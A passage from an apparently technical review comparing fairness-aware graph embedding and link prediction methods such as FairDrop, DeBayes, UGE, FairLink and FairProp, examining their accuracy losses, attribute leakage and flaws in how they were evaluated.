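| PubMed | 2.3 | 8.8 | −0.1 | 1.8 | 5.9 | −4.4 |

Whether FairDrop or DeBayes is more accurate depends on the classifier. On Cora, logistic regression predicts links with an accuracy of 78.0% from FairDrop's embeddings and 72.8% from DeBayes's. The neural network's accuracy is 76.7% with FairDrop and 78.5% with DeBayes. FairDrop is more accurate than DeBayes on three of the five networks with logistic regression and on none with the neural network.

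DeBayes usually hides more of the sensitive attribute but predicts links less accurately with logistic regression than with the neural network. On DBLP, switching to the neural network raises DeBayes's link accuracy by 4.0 points and its representation bias by 43.9. Both increases may come from the tight clusters of co-authors described earlier, which help to predict links but also reveal an author's continent.

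The geometry of the embeddings may also contribute. DeBayes relies on distances between vectors, while node2vec relies on dot products. If the classifiers received the entry-by-entry products of two vectors, a common choice, logistic regression could add them up to get a dot product but could not compute a distance. A neural network could approximate the distance better, but not exactly, because the products don't fully determine it.

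The choice of classifier also changes the comparison between networks. On PubMed, FairDrop's accuracy is 2.3 points below Fairwalk's with logistic regression but 8.8 points below with the neural network, almost the same gap as on Cora. The gap grows because the neural network predicts links from Fairwalk's embeddings much better than logistic regression does (88.1% against 82.1%), while FairDrop's accuracy drops slightly, from 79.8% to 79.3%. Fairwalk's embeddings contained information about links that only the neural network could use, and FairDrop's did not.

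FairDrop appears to lose nothing on PubMed with the forest, but the forest reaches only 76.2% even with Fairwalk's embeddings, 11.9 points less than the neural network. A weak classifier can make the loss from debiasing look small because it was not using the lost information anyway.

### The best classifier for each purpose

A company that uses embeddings would choose the classifier that predicts links best, and an outsider would choose the one that recovers the attribute best, so it makes sense to take the highest of the three scores for each purpose. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) similarly scores leakage from face-recognition embeddings by the strongest of four types of attacker. The table below applies this rule to the scores of Spinelli and colleagues and shows differences from Fairwalk in percentage points.

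| Network | FairDrop: accuracy lost | FairDrop: bias removed | DeBayes: accuracy lost | DeBayes: bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.9 | 7.6 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| DBLP | 5.1 | 39.8 | 1.9 | 10.3 |
| Cora | 7.6 | 13.4 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Citeseer | 5.1 | 19.4 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| PubMed | 8.3 | 11.9 | 5.9 | 0.4 |

DeBayes now removes very little bias on the citation networks, but is 3.5 to 7.1 points less accurate than Fairwalk. Part of this gap may come from its different embedding method. FairDrop removes much more bias and loses somewhat more accuracy. Its loss is still smallest on Facebook, but PubMed has gone from the second-smallest loss to the largest, and DBLP now ties with Citeseer. The collaboration network still has much more bias removed than the citation networks, but its accuracy loss no longer stands out.

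The Facebook row is less reliable than the others. The neural network's scores for Fairwalk and DeBayes are identical there (58.9% with a spread of 1.3), which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

### Why gender prediction reached 99% on Facebook

When Spinelli and colleagues used the vectors of both linked nodes, the neural network predicted gender on Facebook with a balanced accuracy of 99.5% for Fairwalk, 99.0% for FairDrop and 91.6% for DeBayes. With single vectors, its balanced accuracy was 50% to 59%.

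They suggest that information about the relation between two nodes helps the classifier. But friendships on Facebook hardly depend on gender, so even a classifier given one friend's true gender could not predict the other's with close to 99% accuracy.

A likelier explanation, though an inference, is that the same people appear in both the training and test pairs, as suggested earlier for logistic regression. If the split was by friendship, the average user, who has 44 friends, appears in about 35 training pairs, always with the same vector and gender. The neural network can memorise which gender goes with each vector and reuse the answer in the test. This is impossible with single vectors, because each person is in either the training set or the test set. A random forest can also memorise, yet it scored only 61.1% on FairDrop's pairs, which weakens this explanation, although tuning may have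 restricted its trees too much to memorise the vectors.

Biologists have had the same problem when predicting interactions between drugs or genes. *Evaluation of knowledge graph embedding approaches for drug-drug interaction prediction* reports that the evaluation was flawed because the same drugs appeared in both training and test pairs. To fix this, it keeps some drugs out of the training data entirely. *Predicting synthetic lethal interactions using conserved patterns in protein interaction networks* cites earlier work in which models did significantly better on test pairs whose genes had also appeared in training.

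On Facebook, the equivalent test would set aside some users and use only the friendships among them. Öztürk and colleagues similarly require their attackers to predict attributes of people outside their labelled data. Without such a rule, the 99% may mostly reflect users whose gender was already in the classifier's training data. The scores for single vectors are a better guide to what an outsider could learn about other users.

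### What equal averages guarantee

Logistic regression predicts an attribute from a linear score, which is a weighted sum of an embedding's numbers plus a constant. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove that an attribute is impossible to predict with a linear score if and only if every group has the same average embedding. Groups with the same average can still differ in other ways, so a neural network may easily recover an attribute that logistic regression cannot.

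Let $z$ be a node's embedding, $s$ its group, $\mu_s$ the average embedding of that group, and $b+w^\top z$ a linear score. The function $\mathcal{L}$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and it must be convex, as the cross-entropy used by logistic regression is. For a convex penalty, the average penalty within a group is at least the penalty at the group's average score (Jensen's inequality). Therefore

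$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(b+w^\top z,\,s)\bigr]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(b+w^\top \mu_s,\,s)\bigr].$$

If all the averages $\mu_s$ are equal, the score on the right is the same for everybody, so for any linear score, some constant guess does at least as well. Belrose and colleagues also prove the converse for cross-entropy: if no linear score beats the best constant guess, the group averages must be equal. With unlimited data, testing embeddings with logistic regression therefore checks whether the group averages differ.

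Suppose each embedding is a single number, normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups but with standard deviation 1 in group A and 3 in group B. Logistic regression gives every node the same probability of belonging to B because the means are equal. But nodes with numbers far from zero usually belong to B. A neural network can learn to assign a node to B if its number is above 1.57 or below −1.57, a rule that is right for 88% of group A and 60% of group B, for a balanced accuracy of 74%.

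Even a single cut-off does better than chance here, since assigning only numbers above 1.57 to group B gives a balanced accuracy of 62%. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns convex penalties, not accuracy. It covers logistic regression and linear SVMs as normally trained, but not every linear rule.

Belrose and colleagues use the theorem to build an eraser. It rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions, deletes the directions in which the group averages differ, and reverses the rescaling. With two groups, it deletes only one direction. The eraser changes the embeddings less, in mean squared distance, than any other linear edit that equalises the averages. The guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the eraser. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that a logistic regression trained and tested on those same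 data scores at chance by construction, so an auditor learns nothing from that result.

The same limit applies to FairProp, the GNN method of Kariotakis and Konar, which brings the group averages together.

### Removed for whom?

Belrose and colleagues consider an attribute removed when no classifier in a given class can predict it better than a constant guess. A larger class makes the requirement stricter. If the class includes all classifiers, the embedding must be independent of the attribute, which is the condition behind the earlier lower bounds that assume the best possible attacker. They conjecture that no practical edit can achieve this independence without destroying useful information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. They also cite work on non-linear erasers in which protection against one type of non-linear classifier did not carry over well to others.

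The result also depends on what an outsider already knows. In the ten-person network, 40% of northerners and 60% of southerners are engineers. Suppose an embedding consists of one number, 1 for engineers and 0 for teachers. The average is 0.4 in the north and 0.6 in the south. Subtracting 0.2 from every southerner's number makes the averages equal, so logistic regression can no longer predict region. But northern engineers still have 1 and southern engineers now have 0.8, so anyone who knows that Hugo is an engineer can tell his region from his embedding.

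He and colleagues prove that some leak of this kind is unavoidable when a binary label is associated with a binary attribute. If the two attribute groups have the same average embedding, but the embeddings still carry linear information about the label, then the groups' averages must differ among nodes with the same label.

This may explain a result of Belrose and colleagues on short biographies. They removed gender from text embeddings so that logistic regression could no longer recover it, and then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap in true positive rates between men and women narrowed from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the profession classifier on the edited embeddings, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158. With the same embeddings and type of classifier, retraining alone restored 40% of the lost accuracy and reversed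 about two thirds of the reduction in the gap.

### Tests with stronger classifiers

Palowitch and Perozzi (2019), in *MONET*, showed the difference between linear and non-linear recovery on a graph. MONET gives each node one vector computed from its sensitive attribute and another learned from the network. At every training step, it removes from the second vector whatever is linearly related to the first. They tested it on 1,107 political blogs, half liberal and half conservative, using 16-dimensional vectors.

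A linear SVM predicted a blog's political leaning from MONET embeddings no better than from random vectors. A non-linear SVM could still predict it, though less well than from any other trained embedding, including an adversarial one. With MONET's separate vectors but without its removal step, the linear SVM did nearly as well as with ordinary embeddings.

Öztürk and colleagues explain that adversarial training can also shift the attribute into directions of the embedding that the adversary has stopped using. The adversary then scores at chance, but a classifier trained afterwards can still recover the attribute. An adversary's final score is therefore poor evidence that the attribute has been removed, even if the adversary is a neural network. Öztürk and colleagues reduce the problem by also training their adversary on stored embeddings from earlier steps.

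Stronger tests have not become standard for graphs. Surma, Backes and Zhang (2025), in *Fairness and/or Privacy on Social Graphs*, compared several debiasing methods on Pokec and on a network of basketball players. They used a simple model, such as logistic regression, to measure how much the embeddings reveal an attribute. They used a neural network and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, only to guess whether a node had been in the training data.

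In one set of experiments, adversarial filters and a projection method based on MONET reduced leakage of users' gender and players' age, but with a significant loss of accuracy. The test for leakage used a simple model, so the methods may have given little protection against a neural network despite that loss.

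## Link prediction in social networks: UGE and FairLink

*Unbiased Graph Embedding with Biased Graph Observations*, by Wang, Lin and colleagues, compares several sensitive attributes on one network, which the FairDrop experiments did not do. Their method, UGE, removes gender, region and age in turn from embeddings of Pokec.

### A network formed without the attribute

Wang and colleagues assume that a network forms in two stages. Edges first form according to structural properties, such as how many links each node tends to have. Attributes such as age or region then redirect some of these edges towards similar people. UGE is designed to learn embeddings from the network that would have formed if the second stage had ignored the sensitive attribute. Nobody can observe that network, so UGE uses the real one to estimate how it would affect training.

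Let $a_{uv}$ be the combination of attribute values of nodes $u$ and $v$, such as "north, south". The influence of the attributes on a link is the ratio

$$R(a_{uv})=\frac{P(a_{uv}\mid\text{edge})}{P(a_{uv})},$$

the share of edges with that combination divided by the share of all pairs with it. In the ten-person network, 40% of friendships join two northerners. Only 25% of pairs do (UGE's estimate also pairs each person with themselves), so $R$ is 1.6. For mixed pairs it is 20% divided by 50%, or 0.4.

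The first version of the method, UGE-W, reweights the observed edges. If $\tilde a_{uv}$ contains only the non-sensitive attributes, such as job, and $\tilde R$ is the ratio for those, the training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_W=\sum_{(u,v)\in E}\ell(u,v)\,\frac{\tilde R(\tilde a_{uv})}{R(a_{uv})},$$

where $\ell(u,v)$ is the ordinary loss for one edge. An edge appears in the real network with probability $P_M R$, where $P_M$ comes from the structural stage. After weighting, its expected contribution is proportional to $P_M\tilde R$, its probability in the imagined network. If region is the only attribute, $\tilde R$ is 1, so each same-region friendship gets a weight of 0.625 and each mixed one 2.5. The 12 same-region friendships then count for 7.5 in total, as do the 3 mixed ones.

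Reweighting cannot create cross-region friendships for people who have none. The weights also become extreme when such friendships are rare. In Pokec-z, about 95% of friendships stay within a region, so each cross-region friendship counts about 19 times as much as a same-region one if the two regions are equal in size.

The second version, UGE-R, keeps the ordinary weights and adds a regulariser, a penalty on unwanted patterns in the predictions:

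$$\mathcal{L}_R=\sum_{(u,v)\in E}\ell(u,v)+\lambda\sum_{u,v}\left|Q_{a_{uv}}-Q_{\tilde a_{uv}}\right|.$$

Here $Q_a$ is the average predicted score of all pairs with combination $a$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If region is the only attribute, the penalty pushes north–north, south–south and mixed pairs towards the same average score. It therefore also penalises differences between north–north and south–south pairs, which the dyadic parity gap can miss. UGE-C combines the weights and the penalty.

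Wang and colleagues write that embeddings learned from the imagined network are guaranteed to be unbiased. The guarantee holds only if everything else that shapes the network is unrelated to the sensitive attribute. In the ten-person network, for example, a person's job alone would still reveal something about their region.

### Gender, region and age on Pokec

Wang and colleagues tested UGE with node2vec and three GNNs, GCN, GAT and SGC (a simplified GCN). They set node2vec's walk length to 1, so it learned from single friendships. To measure attribute recovery, they trained logistic regression on 80% of the users and tested it on the rest. They reported micro-F1, which equals accuracy when each user has exactly one value of the attribute.

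They measured link prediction with NDCG@10, which rewards a model for placing real friends near the top of a list. Each user's list has 100 candidates, made up of the user's friends in the test set and random non-friends. With $y_k=1$ if the candidate at rank $k$ is a friend and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{NDCG@10}=\frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best possible order}},\qquad \text{DCG}=\sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{y_k}{\log_2(k+1)}.$$

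If a user has two friends on the list and the model ranks them first and fourth, DCG is 1.43. The best possible value is 1.63, so NDCG@10 is 0.88. Random embeddings scored 0.057 on Pokec-z.

The table shows NDCG@10 on Pokec-z before and after UGE-C removed each attribute.

| Model | Untreated | Gender removed | Region removed | Age removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.362 | 0.338 | 0.310 | 0.372 |
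| SGC | 0.498 | 0.477 | 0.464 | 0.463 |
| GCN | 0.387 | 0.349 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| node2vec | 0.549 | 0.521 | 0.451 | 0.500 |

Removing region lowered accuracy the most with GAT and node2vec, where NDCG@10 fell by 14% and 18%, respectively. With SGC and GCN, removing region lowered it about as much as removing age. Removing age with GAT seems to improve link prediction, but this could be chance, since the paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs.

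The next table shows how well logistic regression predicted the attributes from the same embeddings. With random embeddings, it scored 0.49 for gender and 0.50 for region.

| Model | Gender, before → after | Region, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.623 → 0.575 | 0.820 → 0.636 |
| SGC | 0.677 → 0.660 | 0.781 → 0.732 |
| GCN | 0.553 → 0.516 | 0.745 → 0.495 |
| node2vec | 0.525 → 0.498 | 0.842 → 0.637 |

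After UGE-C debiasing with GCN, a linear classifier could predict region from the embeddings no better than chance, but NDCG@10 fell by 12%. With SGC, most of the information about region remained, and NDCG@10 still fell by 7%. A non-linear classifier might have recovered more of this information in every case, as it did with DeBayes.

With node2vec, much of the accuracy loss from debiasing for region was avoidable, because most of it came from reweighting (UGE-W), which removed little of the information about region. UGE-W alone lowered NDCG@10 from 0.549 to 0.482, yet logistic regression could still recover region with a score of 0.801. UGE-R alone lowered NDCG@10 only to 0.535 and reduced the recovery score to 0.649, almost as low as UGE-C's 0.637.

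The recovery scores for age are hard to interpret. Debiasing lowered the score from 0.037 to 0.007 with node2vec, and random embeddings scored 0.0007. But a classifier that always guesses the most common of 100 ages is right at least 1% of the time. The random score is far below that, so it cannot serve as the chance level. Even the score before debiasing may be no better than a constant guess.

Wang and colleagues also measured parity and equal opportunity gaps, using Buyl and De Bie's definitions. They show these results only as plots, for Pokec-n with node2vec. UGE had smaller parity gaps than Fairwalk and the adversarial filters for all three attributes, and smaller equal opportunity gaps for gender and region. For age, all methods had similar equal opportunity gaps. UGE-R and UGE-C train directly on differences in average scores, so their low parity gaps are expected. The filters' task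 was also harder, because they removed all three attributes at once while UGE removed one at a time.

### Does homophily explain the cost?

Region divides friendships on Pokec far more strongly than gender or age does. *Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier* (2018) reports a homophily of 0.03 for gender on the full network and 0.34 for being over 28, on a scale where 0 means no preference. The 95% homophily for region corresponds to about 0.90 on this scale if the two regions are equal in size. *Homophily Within and Across Groups* (2024) finds a slight preference for the opposite sex, with an index of −0.2. For age, *Sampling from Social Networks with Attributes* (2017) finds that 92% of friendships join users on the same side of a split at 31, compared with 81% expected if friendships were random.

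The table compares this order with the average loss of NDCG@10 over the four models on Pokec-z.

| Version | Gender | Age | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGE-W (weights) | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.026 |
| UGE-R (penalty) | 0.012 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| UGE-C (both) | 0.028 | 0.030 | 0.058 |

Homophily is a good explanation for the accuracy lost through reweighting. Friendships show almost no homophily by gender, so nearly all the weights are close to 1 and training hardly changes. For region, the weights make training behave as if half of all friendships crossed regions, but 95% of the friendships in the test set are within a region. UGE-W reduced accuracy most for region with all four models.

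It explains the other losses less well. With UGE-R, removing age reduced accuracy more on average than removing region. UGE-C reduced NDCG@10 by 5% when it removed gender from node2vec embeddings, which contained hardly any information about gender. That loss must come mostly from side effects of the method. Age also has many more values than gender or region, so UGE has less data for each combination of values and its estimates are less reliable.

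These experiments suggest that the loss in accuracy depends on which attribute is removed, even within one network. But they cover only three attributes, and the loss from removing region ranged from 0.006 to 0.099 across embedding models and UGE versions.

### FairLink: a modified network for training

UGE changes how a model learns from the network, while FairLink, introduced by Liu, Chen and Imani (2024) in *Promoting Fairness in Link Prediction with Graph Enhancement*, changes the network itself. FairLink learns an artificial network with the same number of nodes. Anyone can then train an ordinary link predictor on it without adding a fairness penalty.

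The artificial network should teach a predictor nearly the same things as the original. At each training step, a predictor adjusts its weights according to the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that reduces its error fastest. If two networks produce the same gradients throughout, a predictor ends up with the same weights on both. FairLink therefore compares the gradients $g_t$ from the original and $g'_t$ from the artificial network:

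$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{util}}=D_{\cos}(g_t,g'_t)+\gamma\,\lVert g_t-g'_t\rVert.$$

The first term measures the difference in direction, and the second also takes size into account. The fairness loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fair}}$ is the dyadic parity gap in average probabilities. The full objective is

$$\min_{X_f,\psi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{util}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fair}}+\beta\lVert\theta_t\rVert^2\right)\right].$$

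$X_f$ contains the artificial nodes' features, and $\psi$ contains the weights of a small neural network that computes edges from them. $\theta_t$ contains the predictor's weights at step $t$, averaged over random starting points $\theta_0$. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the importance of fairness and of keeping the weights small. Training alternates between updating $X_f$ and $\psi$.

Liu and colleagues tested FairLink on four networks, with ten runs on each. The table compares it with VGAE, a variational graph autoencoder without debiasing. All figures are multiplied by 100.

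| Network and attribute | AUC | F1 | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed (citation), topic | 96.2 → 95.2 | 93.2 → 90.5 | 20.9 → 5.4 | 18.8 → 4.9 |
| DBLP (co-authorship), continent | 90.8 → 88.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 7.4 → 1.3 | 8.5 → 2.2 |
| Google+ (social), gender | 94.9 → 94.4 | 88.3 → 85.3 | 6.4 → 1.4 | 7.9 → 1.0 |
| Facebook (social), gender | 94.7 → 93.7 | 82.4 → 82.4 | 2.0 → 0.8 | 3.8 → 1.6 |

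By AUC, the collaboration network lost the most accuracy, as it did when FairDrop was combined with a GNN. The citation network and Facebook lost almost the same amount, whereas FairDrop with a GNN lost accuracy on Facebook and gained slightly on PubMed. The order by F1 is completely different, with Google+ losing the most (3.0 points) and Facebook the least (almost nothing), although both are social networks with gender as the attribute. The AUC differences are also about as large as the variation between runs. FairLink therefore does not confirm any ranking of network types. It also uses different versions of the DBLP and Facebook data than FairDrop does.

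VGAE is also an imperfect baseline, because the FairLink results come from a different predictor, GraphSAGE. Training VGAE on both the original and the artificial network gives a better comparison. On Google+, VGAE's AUC falls from 94.9 with the original network to 92.7 with the artificial one, and the parity gap falls from 6.4 to 3.4. On DBLP, its AUC falls from 90.8 to 86.2, but the parity gap after debiasing is reported both as 7.4, the same as without debiasing, and as 3.9. On both Google+ and DBLP, the loss of AUC is at least twice as large as in the table above, and the gain in fairness is smaller.

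Another doubt is that Liu and colleagues' two gaps compare average probabilities, which a model can bring closer together without changing how it ranks or classifies any pair. Suppose every probability moved three quarters of the way towards 0.5. The order of the pairs and every yes-or-no prediction with a cut-off of 0.5 would stay the same, so AUC and F1 would not change, but both gaps would shrink to a quarter of their size. On PubMed they would be 5.2 and 4.7, close to FairLink's results. Nothing shows that FairLink works this way, but ruling it out would require measuring the gaps in yes-or-no predictions.

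### Earlier claims of a small cost

*FairLP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022), by a different team from FairAdj, also changes the training network. It adds mixed-gender edges and deletes same-gender ones until both kinds of pair have the same link density. It chooses pairs with few common neighbours, to disturb the structure as little as possible. Across six ordinary link predictors and three networks (Google+, Facebook and DBLP, all with gender as the attribute), AUC fell by no more than 16%.

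This figure is relative to the untreated predictors' AUCs, which ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. A 16% fall from 0.95 would lower the AUC by 0.15, a third of the model's advantage over chance. The parity gap also shrank, by 3% to 67%, leaving gaps of 0.06 to 0.25. With node2vec on Facebook, for example, FairLP had an AUC of 0.80 and a remaining gap of 0.10.

Current, He and colleagues (2022) make a stronger claim in *FairEGM*, that recommendations can be made fairer "at negligible cost to link prediction accuracy". The main version of their method adds a correction vector to each node inside a GNN. It trains these corrections only for fairness and the other weights only for link prediction. On Cora, AUC was 0.730 before debiasing and 0.731 after. The fairness measure compares the mix of topics among each paper's 40 nearest papers with the mix in the whole network, and a score of 0 means no difference.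 It improved from 0.91 to 0.13. On Citeseer, AUC fell from 0.740 to 0.714 and the fairness measure improved from 1.85 to 0.17.

The loss of accuracy looks small partly because the accuracy and fairness figures describe different predictors. Current and colleagues measured AUC with a logistic regression trained on the finished embeddings, but measured fairness on lists of the 40 nearest papers by dot product. A recommender that used those fair lists might be much less accurate than the AUC suggests.

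Second, the untreated model was weak, so its dot products had little accuracy to lose. On Cora, its reconstruction loss, which measures how well dot products reproduce the edges, was 1.29. If the loss is an average over pairs, a model that gave every pair a probability of one half would score about 1.39.

In a later test by Liu and colleagues, FairEGM was substantially less accurate than a stronger baseline, untreated VGAE. Its AUC was 8.1 points lower on PubMed, 9.2 on Facebook, 10.3 on DBLP and 14.6 on Google+. The parity gap fell only from 20.9 to 17.5 on PubMed and rose slightly on Facebook. FairEGM competes with Liu and colleagues' own method, so they may have tuned it less carefully. Part of the AUC difference may also come from VGAE being a better model than the one FairEGM builds on.

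### Newer tests

*k-hop Fairness* (2026) compares UGE with untreated node2vec on two other networks.

| Network | Method | AUC | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political blogs | node2vec | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Political blogs | UGE | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Facebook | node2vec | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Facebook | UGE | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the political blogs, UGE removed most of the parity gap but also more than half of the model's advantage over chance. On Facebook, where there was hardly any gap to remove, it reduced link prediction almost to chance. Weak homophily therefore does not guarantee a small loss of accuracy. The Facebook loss probably comes from unsuitable settings, since reweighting should change little when the gap is so small.

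Mattos and colleagues obtained a very different result for UGE on Facebook, where 97% of its 1,000 top-ranked pairs were real friendships. The share was also 97% for FairEGM, and it was 99% for FairLP. This measure covers only the top 1,000 pairs, and the study has no untreated model, so its results don't show the accuracy cost of debiasing. On the two Pokec samples, UGE scored 90% and 91%, Fairwalk scored 100%, and FairEGM and FairLP ran out of memory. The sensitive attribute on Pokec was probably region, not gender, because only 5% of friendships in the study's data link users from different groups.

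Even the Facebook scores need checking, because when Oldenburg and colleagues repeated part of the study with corrected code, FairAdj's share of real friendships on Facebook rose from 42% to 94%. They did not rerun UGE, FairEGM or FairLP.

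## FairProp: equalising group averages inside a graph neural network

FairProp, a method by Kariotakis and Konar, keeps the groups' average embeddings equal during message passing. Citation networks had the highest calculated error floors, and several methods lost a lot of accuracy on them, but FairProp nearly closed the parity gap on three of these networks and lost at most 0.015 of AUC.

### Propagation and projection

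FairProp modifies APPNP, a GNN that works in two stages. First, a small neural network turns each node's features into a vector without using any edges. Then the model spreads these vectors through the network by repeating the step

$$H^{(t+1)}=(1-\gamma)\,S\,H^{(t)}+\gamma\,H^{(0)}.$$

$H^{(t)}$ contains all the vectors after $t$ steps, one per row. Multiplying by $S$ replaces each vector with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours' vectors. At every step, the model mixes the original vectors back in with weight $\gamma$. Kariotakis and Konar use ten steps and usually set $\gamma$ to 0.1.

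FairProp adds a projection after every step. It shifts the vector $h_v$ of each node in group $k$ by the difference between the overall average $\bar h$ and the group's average $\bar h_k$:

$$h_v\;\leftarrow\;h_v+\bar h-\bar h_k.$$

All groups then have the same average. No other way of equalising the averages changes the vectors less, in total squared distance.

This example uses Ana, Cleo, Gia and Finn from the ten-person network, with only the four friendships among them. Each has one friend in their own region and one in the other, so $S$ is a plain average over three people. Each vector is a single number, and $\gamma$ is 0.1.

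| Person | Region | Start | After propagation | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | north | 9 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| Cleo | north | 9 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Gia | south | 6 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Finn | south | 0 | 4.5 | 5.7 |

Ana's own 9, Cleo's 9 and Finn's 0 average 6, so propagation gives Ana a value of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 9 = 6.3. After propagation, the north averages 7.2, the south 4.8 and all four people 6.0. The projection therefore subtracts 1.2 from each northerner's value and adds 1.2 to each southerner's.

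Both regions now average 6.0, but region can still be inferred from the numbers because the northerners are 0.9 away from 6.0 and the southerners only 0.3. The next propagation step mixes in the original numbers, which reopens a gap of 0.6 between the averages, and the next projection closes it again.

### What projecting at every step changes

A single projection after the last step would also equalise the averages, but it would move all members of a group by the same amount, wherever they are in the network. Projecting at every step spreads the correction along the edges, so nodes surrounded by their own group move more than nodes with many neighbours in the other group.

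The four people above all have equivalent positions, so a single projection and FairProp give the same result. In the chain of friends Ben–Ana–Finn–Hugo, a single projection moves everyone by half the gap between the regions. With $\gamma=0.1$ and enough steps, FairProp instead moves Ben and Hugo, at the ends, by about 60% of the gap and Ana and Finn by about 40%.

Kariotakis and Konar object that a single projection moves nodes in the smaller group further than those in the larger one. In their simulated network of 40 minority and 240 majority nodes, it would move each minority node by six sevenths of the gap between the group averages and each majority node by one seventh. But projecting at every step does not necessarily reduce the minority's average shift. If every node has the same number of links, each group's average shift is the same under both approaches, and only its distribution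 within the group changes. Kariotakis and Konar compare the two approaches only in theory and on the simulated network, so it remains unknown how much accuracy repeated projection saves on real networks.

### Why spread matters as well as averages

For link prediction with two groups, Kariotakis and Konar prove that the gap in average probability between same-group and mixed pairs is at most

$$L\,Q\,\lVert\Sigma\rVert\,\bigl(\delta+(2\alpha_0+1)\,\sigma_0+(2\alpha_1+1)\,\sigma_1\bigr).$$

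- $\delta$ is the distance between the two groups' average embeddings.
- $\sigma_k$ is the spread of group $k$, the root-mean-square distance of its embeddings from their average.
- $\alpha_k$ is the share of same-group pairs that belong to group $k$.
- $Q$ is the greatest length of an embedding, and $\Sigma$ is the matrix that turns two embeddings into a raw score.
- $L$ is the steepest slope of the sigmoid, the function that turns a raw score into a probability. It equals ¼.

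The spread of raw scores matters because the sigmoid is curved. Suppose every same-region pair has a raw score of 0, while a quarter of the mixed pairs score 6 and the rest score −2. Both kinds of pair average 0. After the sigmoid, same-region pairs have a probability of 0.50 and mixed pairs have an average probability of 0.34.

The projection sets $\delta$ to 0 but leaves the spread terms in the bound, so the guarantee can be weak. With two equal groups, spreads of 0.5, and $Q$ and $\lVert\Sigma\rVert$ equal to 1, the bound allows a gap of 0.5. The experiments found gaps of 0.003 or less, much smaller than the proof alone guarantees.

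Kariotakis and Konar also tried a penalty that shrinks the spread within each group. In link prediction, the gap reached zero only when the penalty was so strong that AUC collapsed. If every group has the same average and no spread, all nodes have the same vector. The main results therefore use only the projection.

### Link prediction on citation networks

The table shows AUC, with the gap in average probabilities in brackets. The figures are averages over 20 runs.

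| Network | Untreated APPNP | FairProp | FairWire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.908 (0.031) | 0.897 (0.003) | 0.811 (0.000) |
| Citeseer | 0.885 (0.014) | 0.875 (0.002) | 0.817 (0.000) |
| PubMed | 0.957 (0.081) | 0.942 (0.003) | 0.917 (0.001) |

FairProp lowers accuracy by 0.011 on Cora, 0.010 on Citeseer and 0.015 on PubMed. The drops on Cora and Citeseer are only slightly larger than the variation between runs. FairDrop and FairAdj had higher AUCs than untreated APPNP on all three networks, by 0.013 to 0.060. However, they use different GNNs, so comparing their scores directly with APPNP's doesn't show how much debiasing lowers accuracy.

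FairWire closed the gap almost completely but had a much lower AUC. Kose and Shen (2024), in *FairWire*, add a penalty to the training of an ordinary GNN:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FairWire}}=\sum_k\left|\frac{P_k^{\text{in}}}{n_k}-\frac{P_k^{\text{out}}}{n-n_k}\right|.$$

$P_k^{\text{in}}$ is the sum of the predicted link probabilities within group $k$, and $P_k^{\text{out}}$ is the sum over pairs of one member and one outsider. Group $k$ contains $n_k$ of the graph's $n$ nodes. The penalty is zero when members of each group are, on average, as likely to link to an outsider as to each other. The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

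In their own test on Cora, Kose and Shen report a much smaller drop in AUC, from 0.944 to 0.922, while the gap fell from 0.270 to 0.048. Kariotakis and Konar's version of FairWire reached a gap of 0.000, so the penalty probably had more influence on training in their version.

Kose and Shen's other results show how quickly the loss can grow. For Amazon Photo, a network linking products that customers often buy together, they used product category as the sensitive attribute.

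| $\lambda$ | AUC | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| untreated | 0.970 | 0.327 |
| 0.01 | 0.973 | 0.278 |
| 0.05 | 0.949 | 0.246 |
| 0.1 | 0.884 | 0.178 |

The first reduction in the gap lowered accuracy by nothing measurable, while the last lowered AUC by 0.065.

### Why the loss on Cora is so small

The earlier formula gives a minimum error of 31% on Cora at exact parity, for a test set with equal numbers of edges and non-edges. FairProp's results don't contradict this, partly because Kariotakis and Konar used a different sensitive attribute. They numbered the topics and grouped the papers by whether their topic number was odd or even, so two papers on different topics can belong to the same group.

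If the two groups are equally large and citations between topics don't depend on how the topics are numbered, attribute homophily is about 0.88, compared with 0.50 by chance, and the minimum error is about 14%. Kariotakis and Konar cite Spinelli and colleagues' FairDrop paper for this convention, but that paper treats each of the seven topics as a separate group.

The projection also constrains the embeddings only loosely. It requires the odd and even groups to have the same average, across the 2,708 papers, for each of the 64 numbers in an embedding. Papers on one topic can still form a tight cluster far from the other topics, which helps to predict citations. The small loss of accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how much accuracy would fall if the embeddings hid the topic itself.

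The gap on Cora was only 0.031 even before debiasing, compared with 0.535 for the untreated GCN in the FairDrop experiments. The gap after applying FairDrop also differed between tests. It was 0.529 with a GCN in Spinelli and colleagues' test, but 0.022 in Kariotakis and Konar's.

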